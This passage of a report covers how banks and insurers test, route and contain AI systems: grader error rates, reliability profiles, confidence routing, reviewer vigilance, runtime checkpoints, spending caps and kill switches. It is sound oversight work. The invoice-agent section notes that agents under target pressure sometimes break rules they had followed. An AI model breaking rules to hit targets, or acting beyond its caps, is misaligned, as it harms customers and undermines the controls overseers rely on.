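An AI grader has error rates of its own, and they can swamp the one the firm wants to measure. Suppose a grader catches 90% of wrong answers but also rejects 5% of right ones. If the system's true error rate is 2%, the grader will report about 6.7% (0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 5%). The firm can reverse the calculation if it knows how often the grader errs:

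true error rate = (reported rate − false rejections) / (share of errors caught − false rejections)

Here this gives (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 2%. But the 5% is itself an estimate. If experts checked 100 right answers and found that the grader had rejected five, its true rate of false rejections could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, and the system's error rate could be anywhere from zero to about 6%. Having experts check more of the grader's decisions would narrow this range, but having the same AI grade another 10,000 outputs wouldn't narrow it much.

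Graders can be much less accurate than in this example. Guan and colleagues found that an AI judge was right only 58.0% of the time on questions about company filings, and across their tests it tended to reject correct answers. The judge in the earlier spreadsheet study tended to accept wrong answers instead, so a firm can't assume that an AI grader will err on the side of caution.

A consultant from the accounting firm PwC warns in the pilot report that a grader may be biased if it uses the same model or model family as the system it tests, though PwC had not seen this in its own assessments. A grader from another supplier may also share some of the system's errors.

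### Repeated runs and shadow running

An agent's answers to the same case can vary, so a firm has to run each case several times. If an agent gets a particular claim wrong on 10% of attempts, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Ten runs have a 65% chance of revealing it, and it takes 22 to reach 90%. Repeated runs don't increase the number of distinct cases tested, so 300 claims run ten times each still count as only 300 under the 3/n rule. Hsu and colleagues recommend more runs where results vary or mistakes are costly, but list the right number as an open question.

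The most realistic test before launch is shadow running, in which the AI processes live cases alongside staff but its decisions have no effect. The staff shouldn't see the AI's answers, because they may copy them. For example, an insurer might run 10,000 claims this way and find that the AI and the staff disagree on 600. Experts would then examine all 600, plus a random 300 of the 9,400 claims on which both agreed. If they found three errors in the 300, that would suggest about 94 in the 9,400.

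| | Claims | AI wrong | Staff wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI and staff disagree | 600 | 400 | 250 |
| AI and staff agree | 9,400 | about 94 | about 94 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4.9% | 3.4% |

In 50 of the disagreements, the AI and the staff were both wrong in different ways. An insurer that treated the staff's decisions as correct would have put the AI's error rate at 6% and learned nothing about its staff's accuracy. The estimate for the agreed claims is rough, since three errors in 300 claims is consistent with a total of about 20 to 270 errors.

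Shadow running also has limits. Lenders still can't find out whether refused applicants would have repaid. Agents are even harder to shadow, because an agent's second step often depends on the result of its first. If it proposes an email to a customer, the email isn't sent, so the customer can't reply. The firm has to simulate the reply or let the agent act on a few low-value cases with a spending cap.

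### Checking sources and calculations

A firm can test a system before launch to estimate how often it will be wrong. Software can also check each answer before anyone uses it, which works best when the answer is based on documents and numbers.

Guan and colleagues built FinVerify to check answers about a company's accounts. A language model first breaks an answer into parts and, for every number, records a word-for-word quote from the source, along with the period and unit. Ordinary code then checks that the quote appears in the source and contains the number. Other fixed rules check that the source was public at the time, that the figures cover the same period, that the calculation is right, and that the definition is the standard one. FinVerify accepts an answer only if it passes every check that applies. It rejects the answer if it can prove a violation, and abstains if it lacks the evidence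 to decide.

How well this works depends on the source material. On questions about filings with machine-readable figures, FinVerify made the right decision 97.0% of the time and accepted one wrong answer among the 596 cases it decided. It did much worse on a set of agents' answers to broader questions about company accounts. Only 46.8% of those answers were right. Of the answers FinVerify accepted, 76.7% were right, compared with 56.4% of those an AI judge accepted. Nearly a quarter of the answers FinVerify accepted were still wrong, even though it had declined to decide on about a fifth of the cases.

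Some of the remaining errors are misreadings that are hard to catch. A quote check stops a model from inventing a source, but the model can still attach the wrong period or unit to a real quote. Recalculating the figures alone would catch little, since few of the agents' errors were arithmetic. A bank buying a checking tool should therefore ask whether the tool confirms that a number answers the question, as well as that it appears in the file.

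Checking the intermediate steps can also help. In a lending system, the bank could compare the income the AI extracted with the payslip, then use ordinary code to confirm that the recommendation follows from that income. If the bank checked only the final recommendation, it would miss mistakes that cancelled each other out.

### The Agent Reliability Profile

Each of these tests produces evidence about one version of one system, and a bank with hundreds of agents can easily lose track of this evidence. Hsu and colleagues designed the Agent Reliability Profile, which includes the autonomy tiers described earlier, to record it in a standard form.

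Each Profile makes a four-part claim about an agent: how autonomous it is, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. Here is a shortened version of their example, an agent that investigates alerts about possible money laundering:

| Part of the Profile | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Autonomy | T2: an analyst approves before anyone settles a case |
| Where it works | Retail customers' alerts about two suspicious patterns |
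| Permitted actions | Read case data, analyse it, draft an account, recommend an outcome |
| Prohibited actions | Close a case, freeze an account, contact a customer, file a report |
| Controls | Read-only access to customer data, a full record of each run |
| Not covered | Sanctions evasion, terrorist financing, other countries |
| Expires | After one month, or earlier if the model, tools, scope or controls materially change |

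A test can disprove each part of the claim. If the agent's login lets it close cases, the claim is false, even if the agent has never closed one.

The Profile also has floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions that the bank sets before testing. For this agent, they include the earlier condition that it invent no facts, and another that it attempt no prohibited action.

Three levels describe how strong the evidence is:

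| Level | What the bank has done | What it can claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Asserted | Compiled documents and settings, without running any tests | This is what it believes it has deployed |
| 2. Validated | Tested the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the tested conditions |
| 3. Verified | Had a qualified outsider run the same tests | The same, with independent evidence |

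Each of the four parts of the claim can have a different level, and the overall level is the lowest of them. A bank that hires an outsider to test an agent's controls but only describes the agent's autonomy on paper is therefore at Level 1 overall. To compare agents across banks, an assessor would have to run them in a shared test environment with hidden cases. The proposal treats this kind of testing separately because a shared environment may differ from a bank's own.

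A Profile becomes void if the bank lets the agent take a more dangerous kind of action, moves it to a new area of work, removes a critical control, or changes the model in a way that could alter the tested behaviour. If a shared platform's own claim fails, the Profiles of all agents that rely on it also become void. Smaller changes may require repeating only some of the tests.

The proposal's weakest point is that a floor like "no invented facts" sounds absolute, but the assurance it gives depends on the size of the test. If an agent drafts 300 accounts and experts find no invented facts, up to 1% of its future accounts could still contain one. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take 3,000 graded drafts, and with a one-month expiry the bank might have to repeat much of this grading every month. A Profile would be more informative if it stated the number of cases beside each floor.

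The paper is still a working draft. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that firms have an incentive to describe their agents favourably, particularly at the first two levels. They also say research is needed on which measures best predict real incidents. The Profile does not cover fairness or consumer law, so an agent could reach Level 3 and still unfairly refuse one group of applicants.

### The MindForge toolkit

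The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has taken a broader approach. On 20 March 2026 it announced an AI risk management toolkit that it had developed with 24 banks, insurers and other firms through Project MindForge (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit*, 2026). The toolkit consists of a 26-page handbook for executives, a 173-page operational handbook and 23 pages of case studies (Yeo, *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*, 2026).

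Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* lists the 17 considerations in the executive handbook. Several correspond to the steps of classical validation. Firms should assess each use and its design, test the system thoroughly before deployment, monitor it afterwards, and record and review changes. They should also prepare contingency plans and consider "risk-informed deployment options", which could include shadow running or a gradual launch. DBS, for example, introduced its AI coding assistant in phases.

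| | Agent Reliability Profile | MindForge toolkit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | One deployed agent | All of a firm's AI, including older models |
| Main question | Does this agent stay within its stated limits? | Does the firm manage its AI risks well? |
| Result | A signed claim with evidence | Policies, an inventory, tests and monitoring |
| After a change | Listed changes void the claim | The firm records and reviews the change |
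| Status in late 2026 | Working draft | Published, with case studies from firms |

The two would work well together. A bank could use MindForge to find all its AI systems and rate their risks, then require a Level 3 Profile for an agent that can block accounts and a Level 1 Profile for one that searches internal policies. MindForge alone leaves more to the firm's judgement, and none of its 17 considerations specifies an error rate or how many test cases to run.

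The toolkit matters more now that MAS has finalised the AI guidelines it was written to support. MAS issued them on 7 October 2026, and they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

### What banks publish about their own tests

Standard Chartered's test of an email generator, part of the Singapore pilot, is one of the better-documented cases. The system combines client data with the bank's market outlooks to draft a personalised email that a wealth manager can use. The bank's main concerns included breaking the rules on investment advice.

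The AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025) describes how PwC tested the email drafts for accuracy and consistency. To test accuracy, PwC measured how often the drafts contained invented statements and how often they contradicted the source material. To test consistency, it had the system write the same email several times, converted each draft into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were. The consistency test can detect drafts that differ widely in meaning, but two emails that differ only in whether a fund rose 3% or 8% would probably score as almost identical.

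The pilot's organisers chose not to see any test results, so their report doesn't include Standard Chartered's error rate or the rate it would have accepted. It also omits both rates for UOB, another bank in the pilot, which had an internal chatbot tested with an AI grader, text measures and expert review.

Acceptance thresholds for generative AI are hard to find elsewhere too. *Model validation of a generative-artificial-intelligence-based avatar for customer support in banking*, by Gerhard, Gombert and colleagues, sets out a framework for validating a virtual assistant through independent validation, rigorous testing and human oversight. Sharma withheld test results because they were confidential. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that a bank raised a system's accuracy on legal documents of more than 200 pages from about 66% to over 99% in three months, but this doesn't show whether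 the bank would have launched the system at 97%.

The guest article from Guardrails AI suggests, as examples, that a firm might require a pass rate of at least 95% on a fixed set of tests and no more than one critical failure per 5,000 simulated runs. But if a 5% error rate is tolerable when each mistake costs $400, it is more than 100 times too high when each costs $50,000, so a general pass mark is of little use to a bank that hasn't worked out what its own errors cost.

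Banks have some good reasons to keep their thresholds secret, since publishing them could help fraudsters or invite lawsuits. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether a bank chose its threshold before the test or accepted whatever the system achieved. An examiner can find out by asking for the dated test plan.

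## Which cases go to a person, and do reviewers catch the mistakes?

Firms can send a case to a person when the AI's confidence score is low, the sum is large, the facts are unusual, or a mistake would badly hurt a customer. Reviewing only these cases can remove most of the AI's errors at a fraction of the cost of reviewing everything. But this works only if the confidence scores reliably predict the AI's mistakes and reviewers notice those mistakes. In experiments, people miss many errors, especially rare ones.

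### Choosing cases for review

When a system declines to decide a case and passes it on, it abstains. Low confidence is the usual reason, but a firm can also use other rules to send cases to people:

| Rule | Example | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | Review claims on which the AI is less than 95% sure | Confident mistakes |
| Amount | Review claims above $5,000 | A small error repeated on thousands of claims |
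| Novelty | Review claims unlike those in the tests | An ordinary-looking claim with one unusual fact |
| Type of decision | Review every refusal | Payments on invalid claims |

An insurer can apply all four criteria and review any claim that meets at least one. It might then pay a $900 claim for a burst hose without review, unless the plumber's invoice has a layout the software hasn't processed before.

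Selecting claims for review works best when it uses both confidence and claim amount. If a review costs $12 and catches 70% of errors, then under the break-even rule a $3,200 claim is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong is above about 0.5%, but a $400 claim is worth reviewing only when that chance is above about 4%. With one confidence cutoff for all claims, the insurer would review too many small claims or too few large ones.

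A confidence rule relies on the AI to flag the cases it is uncertain about. Hsu and colleagues see this handoff as the main risk of T3 systems, which handle whole tasks and escalate when uncertain. Ordinary code can apply the amount rule without relying on the AI's confidence. But if the AI also extracts the amount and reads "1.250,00" as 1.25, the rule will treat a large claim as a small one.

### How 400 errors become 145

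Suppose an insurer's AI decides 10,000 claims and gets 4% wrong, which is 400 errors. The insurer automates the 7,000 claims on which the AI is most confident, and the AI gets 0.5% of these wrong, or 35. The other 3,000 go to reviewers and contain the remaining 365 errors. The reviewers catch 70% of those and miss about 110. About 145 errors remain, or 1.4% of all claims.

The result depends on how well the AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

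| Policy | Errors among automated claims | Errors reviewers miss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automate 7,000, good separation | 35 | 110 | 145 (1.4%) |
| Automate 7,000, weaker separation | 140 | 78 | 218 (2.2%) |
| Automate 7,000, no separation | 280 | 36 | 316 (3.2%) |
| Review all 10,000 | 0 | 120 | 120 (1.2%) |

With good separation, reviewing every claim would prevent only about 25 more errors and cost another $84,000, or more than $3,000 per error. If there were no separation, picking the 3,000 claims at random would work just as well.

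These totals leave out any right answers that reviewers change to wrong ones. If reviewers did this to 1% of the correct claims they saw, they would add about 26 errors.

### When confidence is a good guide

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, about 95% of the claims with a score of 95% should be correct.

For routing to work, the AI's scores must be calibrated, and wrong answers must also get lower scores than right ones. If the AI in the example gave every claim a score of 96%, it would be perfectly calibrated, since it gets 96% of claims right, but the insurer couldn't tell which claims to review.

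An insurer can ask a language model how sure it is, but Ren and colleagues report in their survey of AI trading agents that stated confidence is miscalibrated and only partly correctable. The insurer can also run the same claim several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of uncertainty. This detects errors that vary between runs, but not an exclusion that the model misreads the same way every time.

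### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods turn confidence scores into a statistical guarantee, even if the scores aren't calibrated. Suppose an insurer wants a 98% guarantee for its decisions to pay or refuse:

1. It collects 1,000 past claims with known correct outcomes that it didn't use to train the model.
2. For each claim, it measures how much the model doubted the correct outcome. If the model gave that outcome a probability of 90%, the doubt is 10%.
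3. It sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the 981st as its limit. (The general rule is to multiply one more than the number of claims by 98% and round up.)
4. For each new claim, it keeps every outcome whose doubt is within the limit. This could be "pay", "refuse", both or, occasionally, neither.
5. It automates the claims with exactly one outcome left and sends the rest to a person.

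The method is guaranteed to keep the correct outcome at least 98% of the time on average, even with a poor model. But a poor model will leave both outcomes open on many claims, so the insurer can automate few of them.

Even with this guarantee, more than 2% of automated decisions can be wrong. When both outcomes remain, one of them must be correct, so misses can occur only on the other claims. If the insurer automates 7,000 of 10,000 claims, all 200 permitted misses could be among those 7,000, an error rate of 2.9%. Related methods limit the error rate among automated cases directly by testing different cutoffs on past claims.

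Like the 3/n rule, the guarantee assumes that new claims come from the same mix as the old ones, so it can fail after a large flood or a model update.

Even when the guarantee holds, it is only an average across all claims. If the method keeps the correct outcome for 99% of 9,500 ordinary claims but only 79% of 500 serious-injury claims, the overall figure is still 98%. The insurer can calibrate each group separately, but it then needs enough past claims of each kind.

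The past outcomes have to be correct too. If staff wrongly refused a certain kind of claim for years, the method will treat those refusals as the right answers. Recalibration can introduce another bias, because after launch the insurer mostly learns the correct outcomes of claims that people reviewed, which are the harder ones. To avoid this, the insurer also has to check a random sample of the automated claims.

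### Abstention in financial tasks

Evidence from financial tasks suggests that letting a model abstain helps but doesn't make its remaining answers safe. Stated confidence and citations reduced the checking needed in Ahuja's tests, and FinVerify abstained when it lacked evidence, but errors still got through in both cases. Neither result comes with a conformal guarantee.

Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%, possibly because the second gave better signs of which answers to doubt. A bank that chose between them on accuracy alone could pay much more for review.

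Firms also need to review some cases that the AI hasn't flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for US food benefits, where officials have to keep payment errors below a target. In the simulation, 17 jurisdictions reached the target when the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors and people reviewed only flagged cases. Adding ordinary reviews of unflagged cases raised the number to 25, more than the 21 that reached the target with perfect flagging and no ordinary reviews.

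The combined approach was more vulnerable to reviewers' mistakes than to missed flags. An unflagged error could still be found in an ordinary review, but nobody rechecked a flagged case after a reviewer failed to correct the error.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

The claims example assumes that reviewers catch 70% of mistakes. That rate may not hold as the AI improves, because reviewers can become less attentive when an automated system is usually right. This is called automation complacency, and Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders are starting to worry about it.

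People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, even without AI. This is called the prevalence effect, and the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first showed it with a simulated baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later studies found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers too.

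People may miss rare targets because they give up the search sooner when they expect to find nothing, or because they stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If this is also true of claims reviewers, telling them to be more thorough may not help much.

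A better AI can therefore have worse checkers, but this doesn't mean that more errors get through. Applying Wolfe's miss rates to 10,000 reviews at $12 each gives:

| Share of cases with an error | Errors | Caught | Missed | Cost per error caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,650 | 350 | $26 |
| 1% | 100 | 70 | 30 | $1,714 |

In the second row, reviewers miss a much larger share of errors, but far fewer errors get through. Each review also catches far fewer errors, so a firm that assumes its reviewers still catch 93% of them will overestimate the value of review.

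More decisions can cancel out the benefit of better AI. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI makes them easier to produce. If better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate.

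Routing by confidence may reduce the prevalence effect because it concentrates errors in the reviewers' queue. In the claims example, about 12% of the 3,000 reviewed claims contain an error, compared with 4% of all claims. If reviewers had to check all 10,000 claims and caught only 60% of the errors, 160 would remain, compared with 145 when they check only the 3,000 routed to them.

Most of this evidence comes from people searching pictures. The effect may be smaller for claims reviewers, who can follow a checklist and compare each figure with the file, but they probably still miss more mistakes when mistakes are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled data for AI systems also missed more targets when targets were rare.

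### How bankers use AI advice

Published experiments with bank or insurance staff seem to be rare. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one in 2023 with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 of them in banking and the rest in human resources. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

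The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. In the lending version, each received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. The bankers then chose which applicant to lend to in each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants had repaid. The human resources staff made similar choices about whom to hire.

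Some participants decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI, which used both. The AI's grade for each characteristic was visible. Across both professions, the choices showed these biases:

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | Favoured women | Little or no bias | Favoured men |
| Nationality | Favoured Germans | Bias remained | Favoured Germans |

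The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, which favoured men. Human oversight didn't prevent the discrimination, because people's choices also shifted towards men, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

But even when the AI's output clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Because they overrode it so often, they earned no more with it than without it.

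In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. A bank that wants its reviewers to catch unfair refusals may therefore have to make that an explicit part of their job.

The experiment was a game with invented loans, and it measured bias and earnings, not how many AI errors people caught. A bank can't use it to estimate what share of bad loan recommendations its staff would stop.

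### Trusting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

In other experiments, people relied on AI too much. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI had got 76 of them wrong, so the routing did find many of its mistakes. But people who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. One form of AI help made people much more accurate where the AI was right but brought no meaningful gain where it was wrong.

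People can also reject good advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect deception with help from an AI that was right 90% of the time. They scored 76%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. This could matter in insurance fraud reviews if staff are reluctant to believe an AI that accuses a customer of lying.

Reviewers may not notice how much they miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults. Similarly, a claims reviewer might check that a form is complete but not whether the policy covers the damage.

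Which mistake reviewers make more often probably depends on the task. The bankers had their own views about applicants, while someone facing a hard question may have little to go on except the AI's answer. A firm can't tell from these studies which mistake will be more common in its own reviews, so it has to test its staff.

### Ways to improve review

A firm can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors among ordinary cases. If they find 35 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 56% and 81%. Many countries require something similar at airports, where software adds images of fake weapons to scans of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards.

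Planted targets may also improve attention. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. Of 250 ordinary trials, 10% contained a T. Adding 50 trials with feedback, either in one block or scattered among the others, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials without raising more false alarms. They also searched about 8% longer before deciding there was no T.

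Planting targets helped most with targets that resembled the planted ones. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, planting mostly Ts helped them less with finding Os. If an insurer plants only wrong totals, its reviewers may therefore get better at catching wrong totals but not misread exclusions. The planted trials seemed to work by making targets feel more common, so a firm would need many of them. Adding one for every five real cases, as in this experiment, raises the cost of review by a fifth.

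*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in an earlier study, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. Those bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did no better than having two people check each scan.

Approval times and rejection rates are easier to monitor because a firm's software can record them automatically. If about 12% of the claims in a queue are wrong and a reviewer rejects 2%, that reviewer must be missing most of the errors. But a rejection rate near 12% doesn't prove that the reviewer is catching them, since some of the rejected claims may be correct ones. Similarly, nobody can review a medical file in the 1.2 seconds alleged in the Cigna case, but a reviewer who waits three minutes may not be reading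 it either. Becker and colleagues note that forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the prevalence effect.

Firms can learn from human approvals and overrides only if they record them. Ren and colleagues rank ten kinds of evidence by how often studies of trading agents record each, and approvals and overrides come eighth.

A second reviewer would help most if the two made independent mistakes. In the claims example, a second person who caught 70% of the remaining errors would cut missed errors in the reviewed claims from 110 to 33, at about $470 for each additional error caught. But if both reviewers overlook the same kind of mistake, the second would catch far fewer additional errors. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence from visual search as mixed.

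The rule for combining reviewers' judgements also affects how many errors they miss. If three independent reviewers each miss 30% of errors, a majority vote misses about 22%. But if each misses 60%, the majority misses about 65%, more than one reviewer alone. The labelling study found this pattern in one experiment at 10% prevalence, where individuals missed more than half of the targets and the crowd missed even more. If one objection were enough to send a case back, three reviewers who each miss 60% of errors would together miss only about 22%, but they would also raise more false alarms.

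Reviewers could also decide before they see the AI's answer, which would prevent them from copying it. The experiment with 122 difficult questions suggests that copying is a real danger. But reviewers would have to do the whole job themselves, so the AI would save little time. A firm could use this method for decisions where a mistake would do the most harm, and for a random sample of the rest.

A less expensive option is to change what the AI shows reviewers. "Evaluative" AI sets out evidence for and against the possible answers instead of recommending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested it on people choosing which legal provision applied to a report of illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, people with the evaluative display were substantially more accurate. The display helped less with large errors, but people caught those more easily anyway. The task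 wasn't financial, but it is quite similar to choosing the policy clause that applies to an insurance claim.

Paying reviewers more for finding rare errors may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but prevalence had a stronger effect than reward.

### The dispute over human-in-the-loop

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that officials from the Bank of England and an international regulatory body called human review of individual outputs an inadequate safeguard for generative AI. (One version of the article names the body as the FSB and another as IOSCO, which brings together securities regulators.) The officials want firms to make someone responsible for the whole process in which they use AI, as they would for a process without it.

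Many firms have similar doubts. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that, at three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), one member was concerned that errors may become hard to detect as firms use more AI, and suggested that firms may have to monitor the individual parts of a system in real time, rather than its outputs.

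In June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) consulted on 12 practices for AI. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's advice on oversight. In response to the consultation, Shankar objected that the FSB's example of human-on-the-loop oversight relies on the AI's own low confidence to bring in a person, so the trigger isn't independent of the system. MSP Advisory argued in its response that when one AI monitors another, firms should have to design them not to share the same weaknesses.

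But the FSB still supports human approval. In October it said firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must ask for it, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The Bank of England also keeps people involved in its own use of AI. One of its staff called the technology "a copilot, not an autopilot" in Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*.

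Defenders of human involvement reply that people do more than catch errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU AI Act, argues that human oversight also promotes fairness through accountability and empathy. In a case study of lending, the German research institute HIIG considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. For example, a self-employed applicant whose income fell because of illness may need someone who can ask about it and take the answer into account.

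Routine approval seems to be a weak way to catch errors, as the critics say, but the defenders' reasons don't require a person to approve every case. A senior manager can be accountable for a claims process without seeing each claim, as long as the manager can change or stop the process. An employee with the time and authority to reverse a refusal helps the customer more than one who approved it in seconds.

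Appeals also make it easier for reviewers to find mistakes. In the earlier example of review on request, 5% of all refusals were wrong, compared with about 15% of the refusals that customers challenged. The reviewer also hears from the customer, who may have information that neither the AI nor the first reviewer had.

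## How is the damage limited and repaired when a mistake gets through?

Firms limit the damage from AI mistakes mainly by deciding in advance what a system may do, how much money it can move, how fast it can act and who can stop it. Repair takes longer, because the firm has to find everyone the mistake affected and compensate them, usually at its own expense. Slow failures get less attention than fast ones but can hurt more people, because nobody notices them for months.

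### One wrong refusal

Suppose a woman who earns $1,100 a week applies for a $15,000 car loan. After an update, the bank's software reads her weekly pay as monthly pay. The scoring model then overestimates her chance of default, and a program refuses the loan without any employee seeing the file.

| Step | Who acts | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | The monitoring team, or whoever handles her complaint | Notice that refusals have risen, or that her recorded income is wrong |
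| Containment | A manager with authority to stop the system | Pauses automatic refusals and sends those cases to staff |
| Correction | Developers, then independent validators | Restore the previous version and test it on weekly payslips |
| Redress | The lending team | Reopens her application, apologises and compensates her |
| Learning | The model's owner and the risk committee | Add weekly payslips to the standard tests and look for similar faults |

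Approving an applicant's loan a month late may not undo the harm. If she has already borrowed elsewhere at 11% instead of 7%, she will pay about $1,370 more over four years. To put her back where she would have been, the bank has to refinance that loan or pay her the difference.

### Limits set in advance

The bank can set most of its protections before anything goes wrong. Here are some for an agent that pays suppliers' invoices:

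| Limit | Example | Remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted permissions | The agent can prepare payments but has no credentials to send them | An employee may send them without looking |
| Cap on amount | $5,000 per payment and $50,000 a day | Small errors can add up to the daily cap |
| Cap on speed | 60 payments an hour | A slow fault never reaches it |
| Cancellation window | Money leaves two hours after the decision | It helps only if someone checks in time |
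| Rollback | Staff can restore the previous version | Past payments stay wrong |
| Kill switch | One command stops the agent | Work piles up unless someone else can do it |

The caps limit the loss to a known maximum. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the FDIC, warns in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* that an agent could repeat a bad action a thousand times in 20 seconds. If each action cost $400, the loss would be $400,000. With the caps in the table, the same fault would cost $24,000 in the first hour and reach the daily limit of $50,000 after about two hours.

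The bank needs both amount caps, because an agent could split a $12,000 invoice into three payments of $4,000. The payment system also has to enforce the caps, because an instruction in the agent's prompt is much weaker. Agents under pressure to meet a target sometimes break rules they have been following.

Some consumer products already limit the damage an AI agent can do. Robinhood, a US brokerage, gives customers' agents a separate pot of money, hard spending limits and a one-tap off switch, according to *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026). The customer still bears the risk of what the agent does with that money.

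### Checking an agent's action before it happens

A cap is one simple check on a proposed action. In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and a group of financial and technology firms published a white paper on a more general system, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution.

Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components. The first confirms that the agent is registered, and the second holds the firm's rules. The third compares the proposed action with those rules and chooses whether to deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe it. The fourth keeps a log that reveals any tampering.

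Suppose a firm's rules let an agent pay approved suppliers up to $5,000. A $4,800 payment to an approved plumber goes through, a $6,000 payment goes to an employee, and a payment to an unknown account might be denied. But if the agent has misread a $480 invoice as $4,800, the payment still satisfies every rule. SAFR can therefore enforce the firm's limits, but it can catch an agent's mistake only if someone has written a rule that the mistake breaks.

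Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that the white paper isn't regulatory guidance and doesn't set out what supervisors expect. Firms have applied the framework to payments, wealth management and client communications. WealthBriefingAsia's *Compliance Corner* (2026) reports that the next steps are industry pilots and tests in a controlled environment.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, is the best-known example of a firm that automated without an effective way to stop the system. Its software wasn't AI, but an AI agent could fail in the same way.

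On 1 August 2012, Knight started using new trading code that it had installed on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, the setting for the new code activated an old program that Knight no longer used. This program didn't detect when it had filled an order, so it kept trading. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight first put the loss at $440 million, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later put it at more than $460 million.

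According to the SEC, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody treated them as alarms. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it didn't block any orders. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse, because those servers then ran the old program too. A rollback is safe only if the firm knows the previous version works.

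Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days, and a competitor took it over the next year.

Some of the necessary rules already existed. Since 2011 the SEC had required brokers with direct access to the market to have automatic controls that block orders above preset limits. In 2013 Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement case under this rule. New controls followed:

- US exchanges introduced kill switches that can block a member's orders when its exposure gets too large.
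- In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and other central market systems to test their technology, plan for failures and report disruptions. It doesn't cover most brokers.
- Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately.

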